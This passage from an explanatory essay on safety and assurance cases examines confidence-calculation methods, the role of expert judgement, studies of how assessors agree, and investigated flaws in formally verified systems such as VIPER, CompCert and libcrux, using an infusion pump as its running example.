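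Another of their counterexamples uses a Bayesian network by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues. The claim is that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. One input is confidence that this list of hazards is complete. In the original, this input is 85% and confidence in safety is 89.5%. When Graydon and Holloway raise the input to 99.9%, confidence in safety rises only to 90.0%. When they lower it to 0.1%, meaning the assessor is almost sure that the list is incomplete, confidence in safety is still 86.4%.

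This is because one of the network's tables gives a probability of at least 0.8 that the premises are adequate, even if the list is definitely incomplete. With the other inputs unchanged, confidence in safety could not fall below 72%, however little we trusted the list. Zhao and colleagues had called this table "very arbitrary" and said that experts should discuss it in practice.

Methods that multiply err in the opposite direction. One by Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski gives "very low" confidence in safety when an assessor is certain that a system's developers have dealt with four hazards, has "very high" confidence about thirteen more and has "high" confidence about the remaining three. It gives the same result when the assessor is certain about nineteen hazards and has almost no support for the twentieth, so no pass mark would let the assessor accept the decent case and reject the bad one.

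Graydon and Holloway do not claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong. A method that fails on extreme inputs could still do better, on average, than people who calculate nothing. But that would need evidence, and only two of the twelve proposals came with any empirical assessment. One was a survey of experts' opinions. In the other, 31 master's students judged small example arguments, and Cyra and Górski's formulas typically came within about one step of the students' answers on a verbal scale. But the researchers had used the same answers to calibrate the formulas, and nobody knows whether the students were right.

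### A different formula for each reason

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) note that people split a claim into subclaims for different reasons. They consider all the ways the claim could be false, each with a probability, and ask how many of these each subclaim rules out. The method for combining two subclaims then depends on how much they overlap.

Their example has two subclaims about unreachable code. One is supported by testing and held with 0.95 confidence, and the other is supported by static analysis (automated examination of the code without running it) and held with 0.90 confidence. The results below come from applying their formulas to these two numbers.

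| Why there are two subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Independent methods check the same thing | 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 | 0.995 |
| One method rules out nothing that the other misses | The larger of 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Each covers a separate half of the risk | (0.95 + 0.90)/2 | 0.925 |
| The second builds on the first | 0.95 × 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Both must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 − (0.05 + 0.10) | 0.85 |

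The remaining doubt is thirty times as large in the bottom row as in the top one. Choosing the right row can therefore matter much more than choosing between 0.95 and 0.94 for testing, and the assessor has to understand the argument to choose correctly. For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network built for that particular step. They object to generating networks automatically from the argument's diagram, because the diagram doesn't show how the subclaims depend on one another.

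The assessor then multiplies the result by her confidence in a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the step is legitimate. For testing and static analysis, the side-claim is that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. If she is 90% confident of that, the 0.995 becomes about 0.896. This is lower than the 0.95 from testing alone, though Bloomfield and Rushby comment only that diversity "adds little" in this situation. If the two methods turn out to overlap, static analysis has added less than she hoped, but the 0.95 from testing still stands. Using 0.95 for the case where the side-claim is false gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.99.

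### Whether the new method escapes

Bloomfield and Rushby say that their method is not susceptible to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. The formula itself does avoid the counterexample about Zhao and colleagues' list of hazards. The completeness of the list is a side-claim, so the assessor multiplies her confidence in the rest of the argument by her confidence that the list is complete. If she is 90% confident in the rest, the result is 76.5% when she is 85% confident in the list and 89.9% when she is 99.9% confident. When she is 0.1% confident, the result is 0.09%, so someone who thinks the list is almost certainly incomplete no longer gets a reassuring answer.

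The twenty-one hazards are more troublesome. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves use hazards as an example of subclaims that cover separate parts of the risk, so the right formula is a weighted average. With equal weights, this is the average that Ayoub and colleagues used, and it gives the same 0.765 after the proof for the twentieth hazard turns out to be worthless. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas are "not particularly sensitive" to one weak subclaim among many. They reply that the calculation would never take place, because under Assurance 2.0 people calculate confidence only after they have judged the argument sound, and no reviewer would accept a subclaim as true with only 5% confidence in it.

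That is a good reason to trust the whole procedure more than the formula. But the protection comes from the reviewers, and users of Ayoub and colleagues' method could adopt the same rule. The rule also works only for subclaims that are obviously bad. If the subclaims for nineteen hazards are rated 0.95 and the one for the twentieth is rated 0.6, reviewers might let the weak one through, and the average would still be 0.93. Bloomfield and Rushby say the numbers can expose such weakly supported subclaims, which is right as long as someone looks at the individual ratings, but a manager who sees only the figure for the top claim won't notice the problem.

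Graydon and Holloway object that dividing up hazards can raise the average confidence. Subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this objection "contrived" and answer that confidence in each part would be lower than in the whole, as it would be if someone split one test campaign into ten small ones. For hazards the opposite should be true, because anyone who is 95% confident that a broad hazard is under control should be at least that confident about each of its parts. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula allows for weights, which provide a better answer. If the ten parts together keep the weight of the original, the average stays at 72.5%, but someone then has to judge how much of the risk belongs to each hazard.

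It is also unclear what the average measures. Suppose there are twenty hazards and, for each one, the assessor is 95% confident that it is under control. The average is 95%, but if the hazards are independent, the chance that all twenty are under control is only 36%. The average seems to measure how likely the system is to cope with whichever hazard arises next. That is useful to know, but a top claim that the developers have dealt with every hazard is about all twenty together.

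The method is easier to defend for limited uses. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argued that no single measurement can capture confidence. They expected calculation to be most useful for assessing residual doubts and for less critical systems, where developers trade confidence against cost. Suppose the pump's maker can afford to improve either the testing from 0.95 to 0.97 or the static analysis from 0.90 to 0.92. If the two are independent, better testing cuts the combined doubt from 0.5% to 0.3%, while better static analysis cuts it only to 0.4%. Better testing would still reduce doubt more even if all the inputs were somewhat too high.

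Hafver and colleagues prefer not to use numbers. They mark each claim as true, false or uncertain, and use "true" or "false" only if strong knowledge supports that label or the claim is an assumption that someone can control. If the justification for a step is false or uncertain, the claim above it becomes uncertain, whatever the subclaims are. In their example, a machine-learning tool matches human experts at finding cracks in photographs. The claim that it matches experts who inspect the structure in person remains uncertain, because they might find more cracks that way. Good evidence elsewhere in the argument cannot offset this doubt. One drawback is that a trivial uncertainty has the same effect as a serious one. Hafver and colleagues have also not yet tested the method on real cases.

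### How much work the calculation takes

Graydon and Holloway also doubted whether people could apply some of the methods to a full-sized case. Zhao and colleagues' network has twelve nodes and needs nine probabilities and a table for every step of reasoning. A real argument may have thousands of steps and items of evidence. Practitioners have called the extra effort a barrier, and many of them also distrust the numbers.

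In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate the effort needed to assess confidence with a Bayesian network method, a method that uses Dempster-Shafer theory, and their own method, Certus. In Certus, people choose from nine verbal levels of belief and write rules for combining them. For an argument of about 350 nodes, roughly the average size of six published cases, they estimate 13 hours with Certus, 14 with the Bayesian network and 26 with Dempster-Shafer theory.

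The hours are estimates from a model, and nobody was timed doing the work. The model counts the decisions each method requires and multiplies them by an assumed time of five minutes for each rating of evidence and thirty seconds for each decision about how subclaims combine. Diemert and Weber say that they chose these times by intuition and that the results are rough illustrations. They also assume that software defaults will reduce the work in four steps out of five. Without defaults, the estimates are 18 hours for the Bayesian network, 34 for Dempster-Shafer theory and 270 for Certus, whose users would then have to write a rule for every combination of levels.

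The Dempster-Shafer method requires two ratings for each piece of evidence, a decision and the confidence behind it. Most of the gap between 14 and 26 hours comes from the assumption that each rating takes five minutes. If both together took five minutes, the total would be about 15 hours. Another assumption is that an engineer needs thirty seconds to decide, for instance, how far her confidence in the pump should fall if the proof about its controller turned out to be wrong. This matters just as much, because the Bayesian network would need about 69 hours instead of 14 if such decisions took ten minutes each.

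## Why judgement remains: analysis and studies of the people who assess arguments

All the inputs to those calculations are somebody's judgements, including the thirty-second decision about how far to trust the pump if its proof is wrong. Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, explains why explicit arguments cannot completely replace these judgements. An explicit argument has premises and steps that somebody has to accept. If every acceptance required a further argument, nobody could finish a case.

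The pump case contains the sum 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9, which a reviewer checks in her head. She could demand a proof of the addition, and then evidence that the rules of the proof are right, but this wouldn't make any patient safer. Strigini thinks rigour largely consists of arguing explicitly for the hard parts, where people easily make mistakes, and trusting direct judgement on the easy ones. In his view, an assurance case is largely meant to "redirect dependence on judgement to issues on which we can trust this judgement".

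He doubts that people do this well in practice. When they explicitly appeal to expert judgement, they often do so on hard questions, such as what to conclude from a mass of test results, proofs and process records. The expert's opinion then stands in for data or scientific knowledge that nobody has. Other people can't check it, because even the expert may not know what rules she is applying. If she could write them all down, the case could rest on the rules, and other experts could argue about them.

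An expert's judgement can be accurate even when nobody has a good reason to trust it. Strigini suggests that a good reason might be that the expert has enough experience of the kind of problem at hand and has judged similar problems accurately before. He says that assurance cases seldom include such an argument, and that in many important applications it would not withstand scrutiny. For example, nobody could have a record of accurate predictions about software that should fail less than once in 100 million hours, because nobody has observed such software for long enough to check them.

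### Where judgement enters the pump case

The maker of the infusion pump has to rely on judgement in at least five places, even with good evidence for each.

| Decision | What evidence can contribute | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazards to include | Accident records and a search through every component | Whether anything credible is missing |
| Whether to accept a warrant | Factory records showing that all the pumps have the same parts | Whether any remaining difference could affect the stopping time |
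| How much weight to give the evidence | The number of timed stops and the calibration of the timer | What to conclude if the tests look good but a nurse remembers a slow stop |
| What risk is acceptable | An estimated failure rate and the harm that a bubble can do | Whether the pump's benefits justify that risk to patients |
| When to stop | The cost of more tests and the results so far | Whether another month of work would be likely to change the decision |

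The insulin pump case by Hawkins and colleagues shows how much can depend on a single judgement. They consider the doubt that patients might alter their pumps, so that the design documents no longer describe the pumps in use. They accept this doubt because patients are generally responsible, nobody has reported tampering, and the pump's own checks would probably detect it. That seems reasonable, but an engineer who had met patients who modify their pumps might disagree.

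Two people can correctly use the same failure rate and still disagree about whether a risk is acceptable, because one sees more of it than the other. Suppose the infusion pump fails to stop for air once in 10,000 demands, and a hospital has 500 demands a year. The hospital should expect one failure every twenty years, which its manager may regard as negligible. A regulator responsible for 2,000 such hospitals should expect a hundred failures a year.

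### Making the judgements visible

Hawkins and colleagues, at the universities of York and Virginia, developed a way to record these judgements so that other people can challenge them. They call any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence an assurance deficit. Even a clean software test report can leave several. The tests may not cover every requirement, the testers may not have followed the procedure or may have tested a different version, and the results may have been lost or altered before they were analysed.

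They deal with these deficits in the confidence argument, which they keep separate from the safety argument. They attach a part of the confidence argument to each assertion in the safety argument that some subclaims are enough to establish a claim, that a piece of context such as the hazard list is appropriate, or that an item of evidence supports a claim. In each part, they give reasons to believe the assertion, identify the assurance deficits and argue that the remaining ones are tolerable.

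The writers decide whether a deficit is tolerable by asking how likely further investigation is to turn up evidence against the assertion, and how much the rest of the argument depends on that assertion. In the insulin pump case, one deficit is that the word processor might have corrupted the design document. The writers tolerate it because nobody has reported such a fault, and because tests of the finished pump would probably reveal any important error.

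The infusion pump's maker could ask the same questions about not having timed its software on a low battery. Processors often slow down to save power, so a test might well reveal a problem, and a slow enough processor would make the top claim false. The maker should therefore run the test. This approach works only if somebody has noticed that the test is missing, but that is probably easier to notice than the processor dropping to half speed, because an engineer can find a missing test by comparing the test conditions with the conditions of use.

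Once the maker knows about a deficit, it can change the pump's design, restrict how hospitals use the pump, add an independent source of evidence or improve the existing evidence. It can't remove every deficit, so it also needs a rule for when to stop. Regulators often want risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and the York group's counterpart for assurance is to be as confident as reasonably practical. Hawkins and colleagues want the effort spent on a deficit to reflect the risk it creates, and they leave it to experts to assess that risk.

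The expert still has to use judgement, but only about whether a low-battery test would be likely to change the result, not about whether the pump is safe. An engineer who has worked with many processors may have the relevant experience and record that Strigini asks for. But some deficits concern new features that nobody has worked with, so no expert will have that experience or record.

The method is also subject to Strigini's regress. Its users keep breaking down their reasons until no reasonable observer would deny that the evidence supports the assertion, so somebody has to decide what a reasonable observer would deny. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a large case may have too many assertions to write a confidence argument for each. They would prioritise those that matter most for reducing risk, and choosing them also takes judgement.

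Some of the evidence may be opinion. Another laboratory can repeat the timed stops and should get roughly the same results. But if an inspector reports that the pump's code is clear and well organised, a second inspector can only offer another opinion, and if the two disagree, no instrument can show which is right. A confidence argument can help by stating the inspector's qualifications, what she examined and whether she works for the maker, which gives readers something to challenge.

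### Three meanings of "subjective"

Kelly writes that "absolute safety is an unobtainable goal", and that safety cases exist to "convince someone that the system is safe enough" by some standard of tolerable risk. An argument that convinces one reader may not convince another. In practice, a review is partly a negotiation between the engineer who defends the case and the assessor who attacks it, and it ends when they reach a position both can accept.

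Calling a safety argument subjective can mean at least three things: that the judgement depends on the assessor's values, that it depends on what she knows, or that it is arbitrary.

Judgements about acceptable risk depend on values. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* defines AI safety as freedom from "unacceptable risk of harm" caused by the use of AI, and separates the measurable side of risk, such as likelihood and severity, from the judgement of what is acceptable. Suppose two hospital board members agree that the new pump would harm slightly fewer patients than the old one, but that nurses could not prevent the harm it did cause. One cares only about the total number of patients harmed, while the other gives extra weight to harm that staff cannot prevent. More testing would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the facts.

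Other judgements depend on what the assessor knows. The engineer who has discovered the low-battery mode is right to reject the pump's timing claim, while a reviewer who has never heard of that mode may be justified in accepting it. *Assuring AI safety* describes a safety case as providing fallible knowledge, because new information can defeat the evidence behind it. Such differences are common, since developers usually know more about their system than regulators do, as Kelly (2011) notes in *Introduction to Safety Cases*. Sharing information can reduce these disagreements, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has. In another talk that year, *Reasoning about Software Safety Integrity and Assurance*, Kelly pointed out that it is hard to reason about software failure in terms of probability.

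A judgement is arbitrary if the relevant facts and values do not constrain it, as with a choice of favourite colour. If safety assessments were arbitrary, two reviewers with the same information and values could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

The arguments so far show that safety judgements depend on values and knowledge, but not that they are arbitrary. Strigini's regress shows that people must accept some things without further argument, but it doesn't follow that they may accept anything. A reviewer who knows that the timer is jammed but still relies on its readings is wrong. Judgements could still be erratic in practice, for example if a reviewer would approve a case on Monday and reject it on Friday. Researchers could test this by giving several assessors the same case, background information and definition of acceptable risk, and seeing how often they agree.

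### Whether assessors agree

Controlled studies of this kind are rare, partly because companies seldom publish real assurance cases, which often contain trade secrets and descriptions of remaining risks. The closest studies were designed to answer other questions.

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, had two reviewers look for fallacies in three industrial safety cases. The 45 fallacies that Rushby and Graydon disagree about came from these cases. This suggests that trained readers can find many weaknesses in professional work, but two people are far too few to estimate how often assessors in general would agree. The total doesn't measure agreement either, because two reviewers who each found twenty-five fallacies could have found nearly the same ones or almost entirely different ones.

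The master's students who rated arguments for Cyra and Górski were a larger group with a shared task, but they were not experienced assessors making a real decision.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) offers an indirect comparison. Two analysts read the same interview transcripts and labelled each passage with up to three codes from a shared list. Working separately, they agreed on an average of 57% of the detailed codes for each passage, compared with about 2% expected by chance. After they met to discuss their differences, agreement rose to 97%.

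This was a study of interviews, so the percentages do not measure how often safety assessors agree. But the analysts' task resembles an assessor's because both involve interpreting the same text using common criteria. The analysts could keep their original codes and could also change the codes' definitions. They may have come to agree because each noticed things the other had missed, or because people who have to work together dislike disagreeing. A unanimous verdict in a safety review could have the same two explanations. If reviewers wrote down their verdicts before they met, we could at least see how much of the agreement came from the meeting.

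### Whether experts are accurate

Assessors can agree with each other and still be wrong. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, ask whether safety analysts are justified in trusting human estimates of how likely an event is. Analysts usually trust experts more than non-experts, groups more than individuals, and formal methods of collecting estimates more than informal ones. Using the more trusted source or method makes people more confident in the analysis, but it may not make the analysis more valid.

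Rae and Alexander find that experts' estimates of risk are not more accurate, that methods of combining them do not improve validity, and that people currently use such estimates in ways the evidence does not support. If they are right, the maker of the pump cannot turn a guess about its failure rate into good evidence by asking a senior engineer, or by asking six and averaging their answers.

Experts are still useful in assurance, because estimating the chance of a rare event is only one of their tasks. An expert may be bad at it and still be much better than a layperson at noticing that a timer has jammed or that a proof assumes a full-speed processor. Rae and Alexander also say that people should validate a risk analysis according to how they use it. A maker deciding which of two hazards to work on first only needs estimates that put them in the right order. Showing that failures happen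 less than once in 10,000 demands is much harder, because the numbers themselves have to be about right.

Strigini reports that people judge probabilities much better when they can count events than when they must reason about probability in the abstract. An engineer may therefore give a better estimate when asked "of the last 200 products like this, how many had a timing fault after release?" than when asked "what is the probability of a timing fault?" Strigini also reports that people with training in probability make serious mistakes when they rely on intuition instead of calculating.

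Another approach is to test the experts. In the Classical Model, a method associated with the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn, giving a range as well as a best guess for each. If an expert is 90% sure of each range, about nine in ten should contain the true value, and if only four in ten do, she is overconfident. Analysts then give more weight to the experts whose ranges were both accurate and narrow. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list applications in nuclear safety, civil aviation and the management of a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

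This puts into practice Strigini's demand for a record of accurate judgement. Pursuit's *Harnessing the power of experts*, an article about biosecurity research, likewise treats past performance on similar questions as the only guide to how accurate someone will be. But deciding which questions are similar also takes judgement. Analysts could test the pump's engineers on the failure rates of motors and sensors, which have long service records. They would then have to judge whether an engineer who is accurate about motors will also be accurate about undiscovered software faults, and there may be no data to check that judgement.

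Simple averaging is also risky. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, finds that the percentage errors in experts' forecasts have very fat tails, so enormous errors are much more common than under a bell curve. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026), he uses simulated data to show that the average of fat-tailed data may never settle on a stable value, however many numbers are included.

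For example, suppose nine engineers estimate that the pump fails once in 10,000 demands, and a tenth says once in 50. The average is about 1 in 480, which matches nobody's estimate and is determined almost entirely by the tenth engineer's. A larger panel would dilute her estimate, but would also be more likely to include someone even further from the rest. If 98 engineers say 1 in 10,000, one says 1 in 50 and another says 1 in 2, the average is about 1 in 190. Taking the median would avoid this problem, but it would also ignore the warning from the engineer who said 1 in 50, who may be the only one who knows about the battery.

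### Whether notations and checklists help

If people's unaided judgement is unreliable, better tools for reading arguments might improve it. Kelly quotes a paragraph from a real safety case with so many cross-references that it is hard to tell what the paragraph claims. He reports that companies that adopted Goal Structuring Notation found their arguments easier to understand, had better discussions and took less time to agree. This experience is useful, but it comes from companies that chose to use the notation, with no comparison group. People may also have agreed faster because neat diagrams led them to ask fewer questions.

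Diagrams can help a writer set out an argument, but Yuan and Kelly say that the existing notations give little help with challenging one. According to *Support for argument structures review and assessment*, several methods can find missing or faulty links in an argument but do not address the strength and validity of the evidence. In the pump case, such a method might reveal that no evidence supports the claim about the motor, but it would not flag ten measurements from a jammed timer.

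The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018) provides a staged process for reviewing arguments and a list of common errors, including "leaps of faith". The first version came from a consensus among users in universities and industry. Consensus is a sensible way to collect good advice, but it doesn't measure whether reviewers who follow the advice find more faults. The same gap exists for safety cases as a whole. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021), in *Safety Cases*, observe that supporters have justified safety cases with theories such as Toulmin's and with plausible, common-sense arguments.

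McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers it infeasible to show a correlation between software safety standards and accidents. He proposes to test whether good standards reduce uncertainty more than poor ones, and whether the stricter levels within a standard reduce it more than the laxer ones, which researchers could study without waiting for accidents.

Researchers could run a simple experiment to test a checklist by planting faults in a case. They could leave the low-battery condition out of the pump case, put in an uncalibrated timer and give the altered case to forty reviewers, half of them with the checklist. They could count how many of the faults each group found and how many sound steps it wrongly rejected. The result would apply only to faults the researchers could think of, but it would be better evidence than a company's impression that its meetings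 had improved.

### What nineteen practitioners reported

Diemert and colleagues asked people who work on assurance cases how they decide whether to trust them. They invited 29 people from their own professional networks and interviewed 19, who had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Nine had worked on cases for cars, six on defence systems and three on nuclear systems. The table shows some of the methods they had used and the obstacles they described.

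| Method or obstacle | Participants, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Looking for defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Examining each step of the reasoning in turn | 5 |
| Calculating confidence for a real system | 2 |
| Obstacle: extra work | 13 |
| Obstacle: inadequate guidance | 12 |
| Obstacle: subjectivity | 9 |
| Obstacle: doubt about whether the assessment itself is trustworthy | 9 |

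All the participants used review, but some trusted it more than others. One called open discussion between reviewers and authors the best way to gain confidence. Another thought people rely too much on peer review. "Review" also covers very different activities, from correcting spelling to asking whether each claim follows from the ones below it. Only five participants described checking claims in this way.

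Practitioners use defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument, partly to counter confirmation bias. One interview participant's organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product. When it first searched systematically for defeaters, it found about 25 new problems, about 12 of which were hard to fix. This suggests that the earlier cases had made people more confident than they should have been. It is weaker evidence for the method itself, because nobody knows how many of the problems a fresh team would have found by other means. Participants also complained that it is unclear when to stop looking for defeaters.

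Thirteen of the nineteen participants had a negative opinion of calculating confidence, and eleven of those thirteen knew about the methods but had never used them on a real system. Their opinions are therefore poor evidence about how the methods perform, though they help explain why few people use them. One participant asked "then who do we trust?" if two people entered totally different numbers. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Twenty years earlier, Strigini had similarly warned that results affect decisions even when people know the results are untrustworthy.

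The sample was small and came from the researchers' own contacts, so its percentages may not hold for the profession. Diemert and colleagues also summarise five earlier surveys, which reached 133 people in total. One of these, *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), drew on nine interviews and also found that practitioners had trouble managing confidence. All of these surveys used interviews or questionnaires, which can show what people do and what they think of it, but not whether their verdicts on a case are correct. Seventeen of the nineteen respondents said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, but people might say the same of a review that was pleasant but ineffective.

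Fourteen participants had used the results of these assessments to communicate with managers and others with an interest in the system, but only six to support a decision to deploy it. Strigini suspects that judgements become more persuasive as people pass them on in this way. The engineer who gives an opinion knows how weak its basis is, but the manager who receives it may not, and so may be more confident than the engineer. The opinion can also become an anchor, a starting point from which people move too slowly when new evidence arrives. An engineer might write that the pump is "probably fine on a low battery, not tested", and find a month later that someone has written "timing verified" in the summary for the hospital. Strigini offered this as a plausible effect and called for empirical study. Researchers could begin by separately asking engineers and managers on the same project how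 confident they are in the same claim.

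## When proofs and safety cases misled: investigated failures

Strigini's worry that opinions grow firmer as people pass them on describes fairly well what happened to the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s. Computer scientists at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, designed it for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power control. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the designers set out to provide a formal specification and a formal proof that the detailed design implemented it correctly, because nobody can test a microprocessor exhaustively. The person who worked on the proof knew exactly what it covered, but the people who bought the chip read stronger claims about it.

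### What the VIPER proofs covered

RSRE hired a group at the University of Cambridge to do part of the verification between 1986 and 1987. Avra Cohn did the proofs with HOL, a program for constructing proofs step by step in formal logic. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn later quoted two pieces of promotional material that overstated what had been proved. One offered "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". The other said there was such a proof for the "gate-level logic design", the layout of the chip's elementary switching circuits.

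| Description of VIPER | What it covers | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | How each instruction changes the memory and the visible registers | The standard for the other levels |
| Major state model | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Cohn proved that it matches the top level |
| Block model | The instruction decoder, arithmetic unit and memory, and the data passing between them | Cohn worked out how it behaves, but did not finish proving that it matches the top level |
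| Gate-level design | The circuits | No formal proof; one of the designers checked it by a kind of simulation |

The one finished proof established less than it might seem to. Both descriptions used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, so the proof didn't depend on what the unit did and would have held even if it added incorrectly. The work on the block model covered the arithmetic, but it assumed that nobody reset the machine in the middle of an instruction and that it never timed out. The top-level specification didn't mention resets or time-outs, so no proof based on it could show that VIPER handled them safely.

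Cohn also found minor errors in the top-level specification and the major state model. The finished chips did not seem to contain these errors. Manufacturers were already building the chips when the Cambridge work on the major state model began, and they seem to have worked from different documents. This mismatch means there is no guarantee that the chips share the verified models' strengths. Cohn herself swapped the names of two lines when she translated the block diagram into logic. She deduced plausible results from the wrong diagram and noticed the mistake only when she happened to inspect the diagram again.

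In May 1991 the MP Tam Dalyell asked the Ministry of Defence what it was doing about the questions from Cambridge. The minister replied that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved", that nobody had found an error in its design, and that it was still the best microprocessor available for safety-critical work (Hansard, 1991). He added that no safety-critical system under the ministry's control used it. The advertisements could still be wrong even if all of this was true, because a design can have no known errors and still lack a proof.

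The minister declined to say more because of "current legal proceedings". Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER technology from the ministry, had sued it that year, alleging among other things that the design lacked the promised proof. Charter had published one of the brochures from which Cohn took her first quotation. The company went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court had to decide what counts as a proof.

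*The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) argues that the controversy reflected a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. This view has some merit, since mathematicians rarely write out every logical step of what they call a proof. But it does little to defend the advertisements. According to Cohn, VIPER's own designers understood verification to mean a complete formal proof in an explicit logic, and the gate-level claim was false by that standard.

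### Bug hunts in verified software

Critics of the VIPER chip found gaps in its proof but no fault in the chip itself. Later researchers who looked for faults in verified software found some.

Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

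The developers of the CompCert compiler had proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of a program. Yang and colleagues found that it produced wrong code because of errors in its front end, which reads the source code and which the proof did not cover at the time. Another bug was in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. Some PowerPC instructions have room for only a 16-bit number, but the model left out this limit because the developers assumed that the assembler, which runs next, would reject anything larger. It did, so the user got an error message instead of a faulty program.

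Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster, but none in CompCert, where those stages had proofs. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent testing it, the version of CompCert under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. This is probably the best evidence that proof works, because verified and unverified compilers went through the same test.

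In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. In a distributed system, several computers have to stay consistent even if messages go missing. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols, which are the hardest part to get right and the part the proofs were about.

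Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about what lay outside the proof. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network never delivered the same message twice, but real networks sometimes do. One of the bugs in the verification tools is more alarming, because the tool could report a successful check after the prover had crashed. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing kit for the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Developers who know what a proof leaves out therefore have a good idea of where to test.

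### Flaws in a verified cryptographic library

The most recent case resembles VIPER in how the developers described their product. Cryspen, which also appears under the name CE Labs, develops the cryptographic library libcrux. *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (Symbolic Software, 2026) quotes Cryspen's marketing, which promised "the highest level of assurance". *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs.

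Nine of the thirteen flaws were in unverified code. One concerned the order in which different versions of the code stored bytes and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, an integer overflow led the software to reuse a nonce, a number that should never appear twice with the same encryption key.

The other four were in specifications and proofs. The material for ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers, had a wrong constant, a missing mathematical step and a false proof about converting data into bytes. The material for ML-DSA, a method of signing messages, had a wrong rule for multiplication. That error undermined other proofs, which took the behaviour of certain processor instructions as axioms.

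The false proof differs from the other failures because a sound proof checker should not accept it. Either the proof relied on a false statement that its writers told the checker to assume, or nobody ran the checker on it. Kobeissi compared libcrux with a verified library from Amazon and found the same types of failure in both. The libraries differed in how well their developers managed these failures, for example by documenting what the proofs covered and rerunning the proofs automatically when the code changed.

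Cryspen replied in February 2026, a week after the first findings, with *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. The reply acknowledges that parts of libcrux are still unverified and says that the code repository documents which properties the developers have proved for each module. It also said that nobody had so far found bugs in the verified code, a statement that Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) quotes and disputes.

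Both sides might be right. A specification can contain a wrong constant while the running program has the correct one, just as VIPER's chips seem to have escaped the errors in their specification. But if the program is right and the specification is wrong, the proof can't have established that they match. A customer who paid for a proof would want to know that, even if the software works. The quarrel has become bitter, and Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. Kobeissi, who did the counting, works for Symbolic Software, so the classification into thirteen faults is one side's, though the code is public and others can check it.

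*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) next examines hax, which translates Cryspen's programs from Rust into F*, a language for writing proofs. The proofs are about the translation, so they protect users only if the translation is faithful. Hax works in 35 phases, and Kobeissi argues that some distort details that matter for security.

The table sorts these problems by where they lay. A bug can belong in two columns, because unverified code often causes harm by breaking an assumption of the proof.

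| System | Specification or model | Assumptions | Unverified code | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Minor errors at two levels; two swapped names in a model | No resets or time-outs | Gate-level design, with no known fault | None reported |
| CompCert | PowerPC model without a size limit | The assembler would catch large numbers | Wrong code from the front end | None reported |
| IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi | 3 bugs | For example, that no message arrives twice | 11 bugs | 2 bugs |
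| libcrux and hpke-rs | Wrong constant, missing step, wrong multiplication rule | Unsound axioms about processor instructions; perhaps the false proof | 9 vulnerabilities | Possible distortions in translation |

Only one of these entries, the false proof in libcrux, is an error in the steps of a proof. The pump example would lead us to expect roughly this, since its proof was correct and its motor restarted anyway. The counts are not a reliable guide to which column is most dangerous, because researchers looked hardest where they expected bugs, and people easily miss a fault in a specification when they test against that specification.

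### How the Nimrod safety case went wrong

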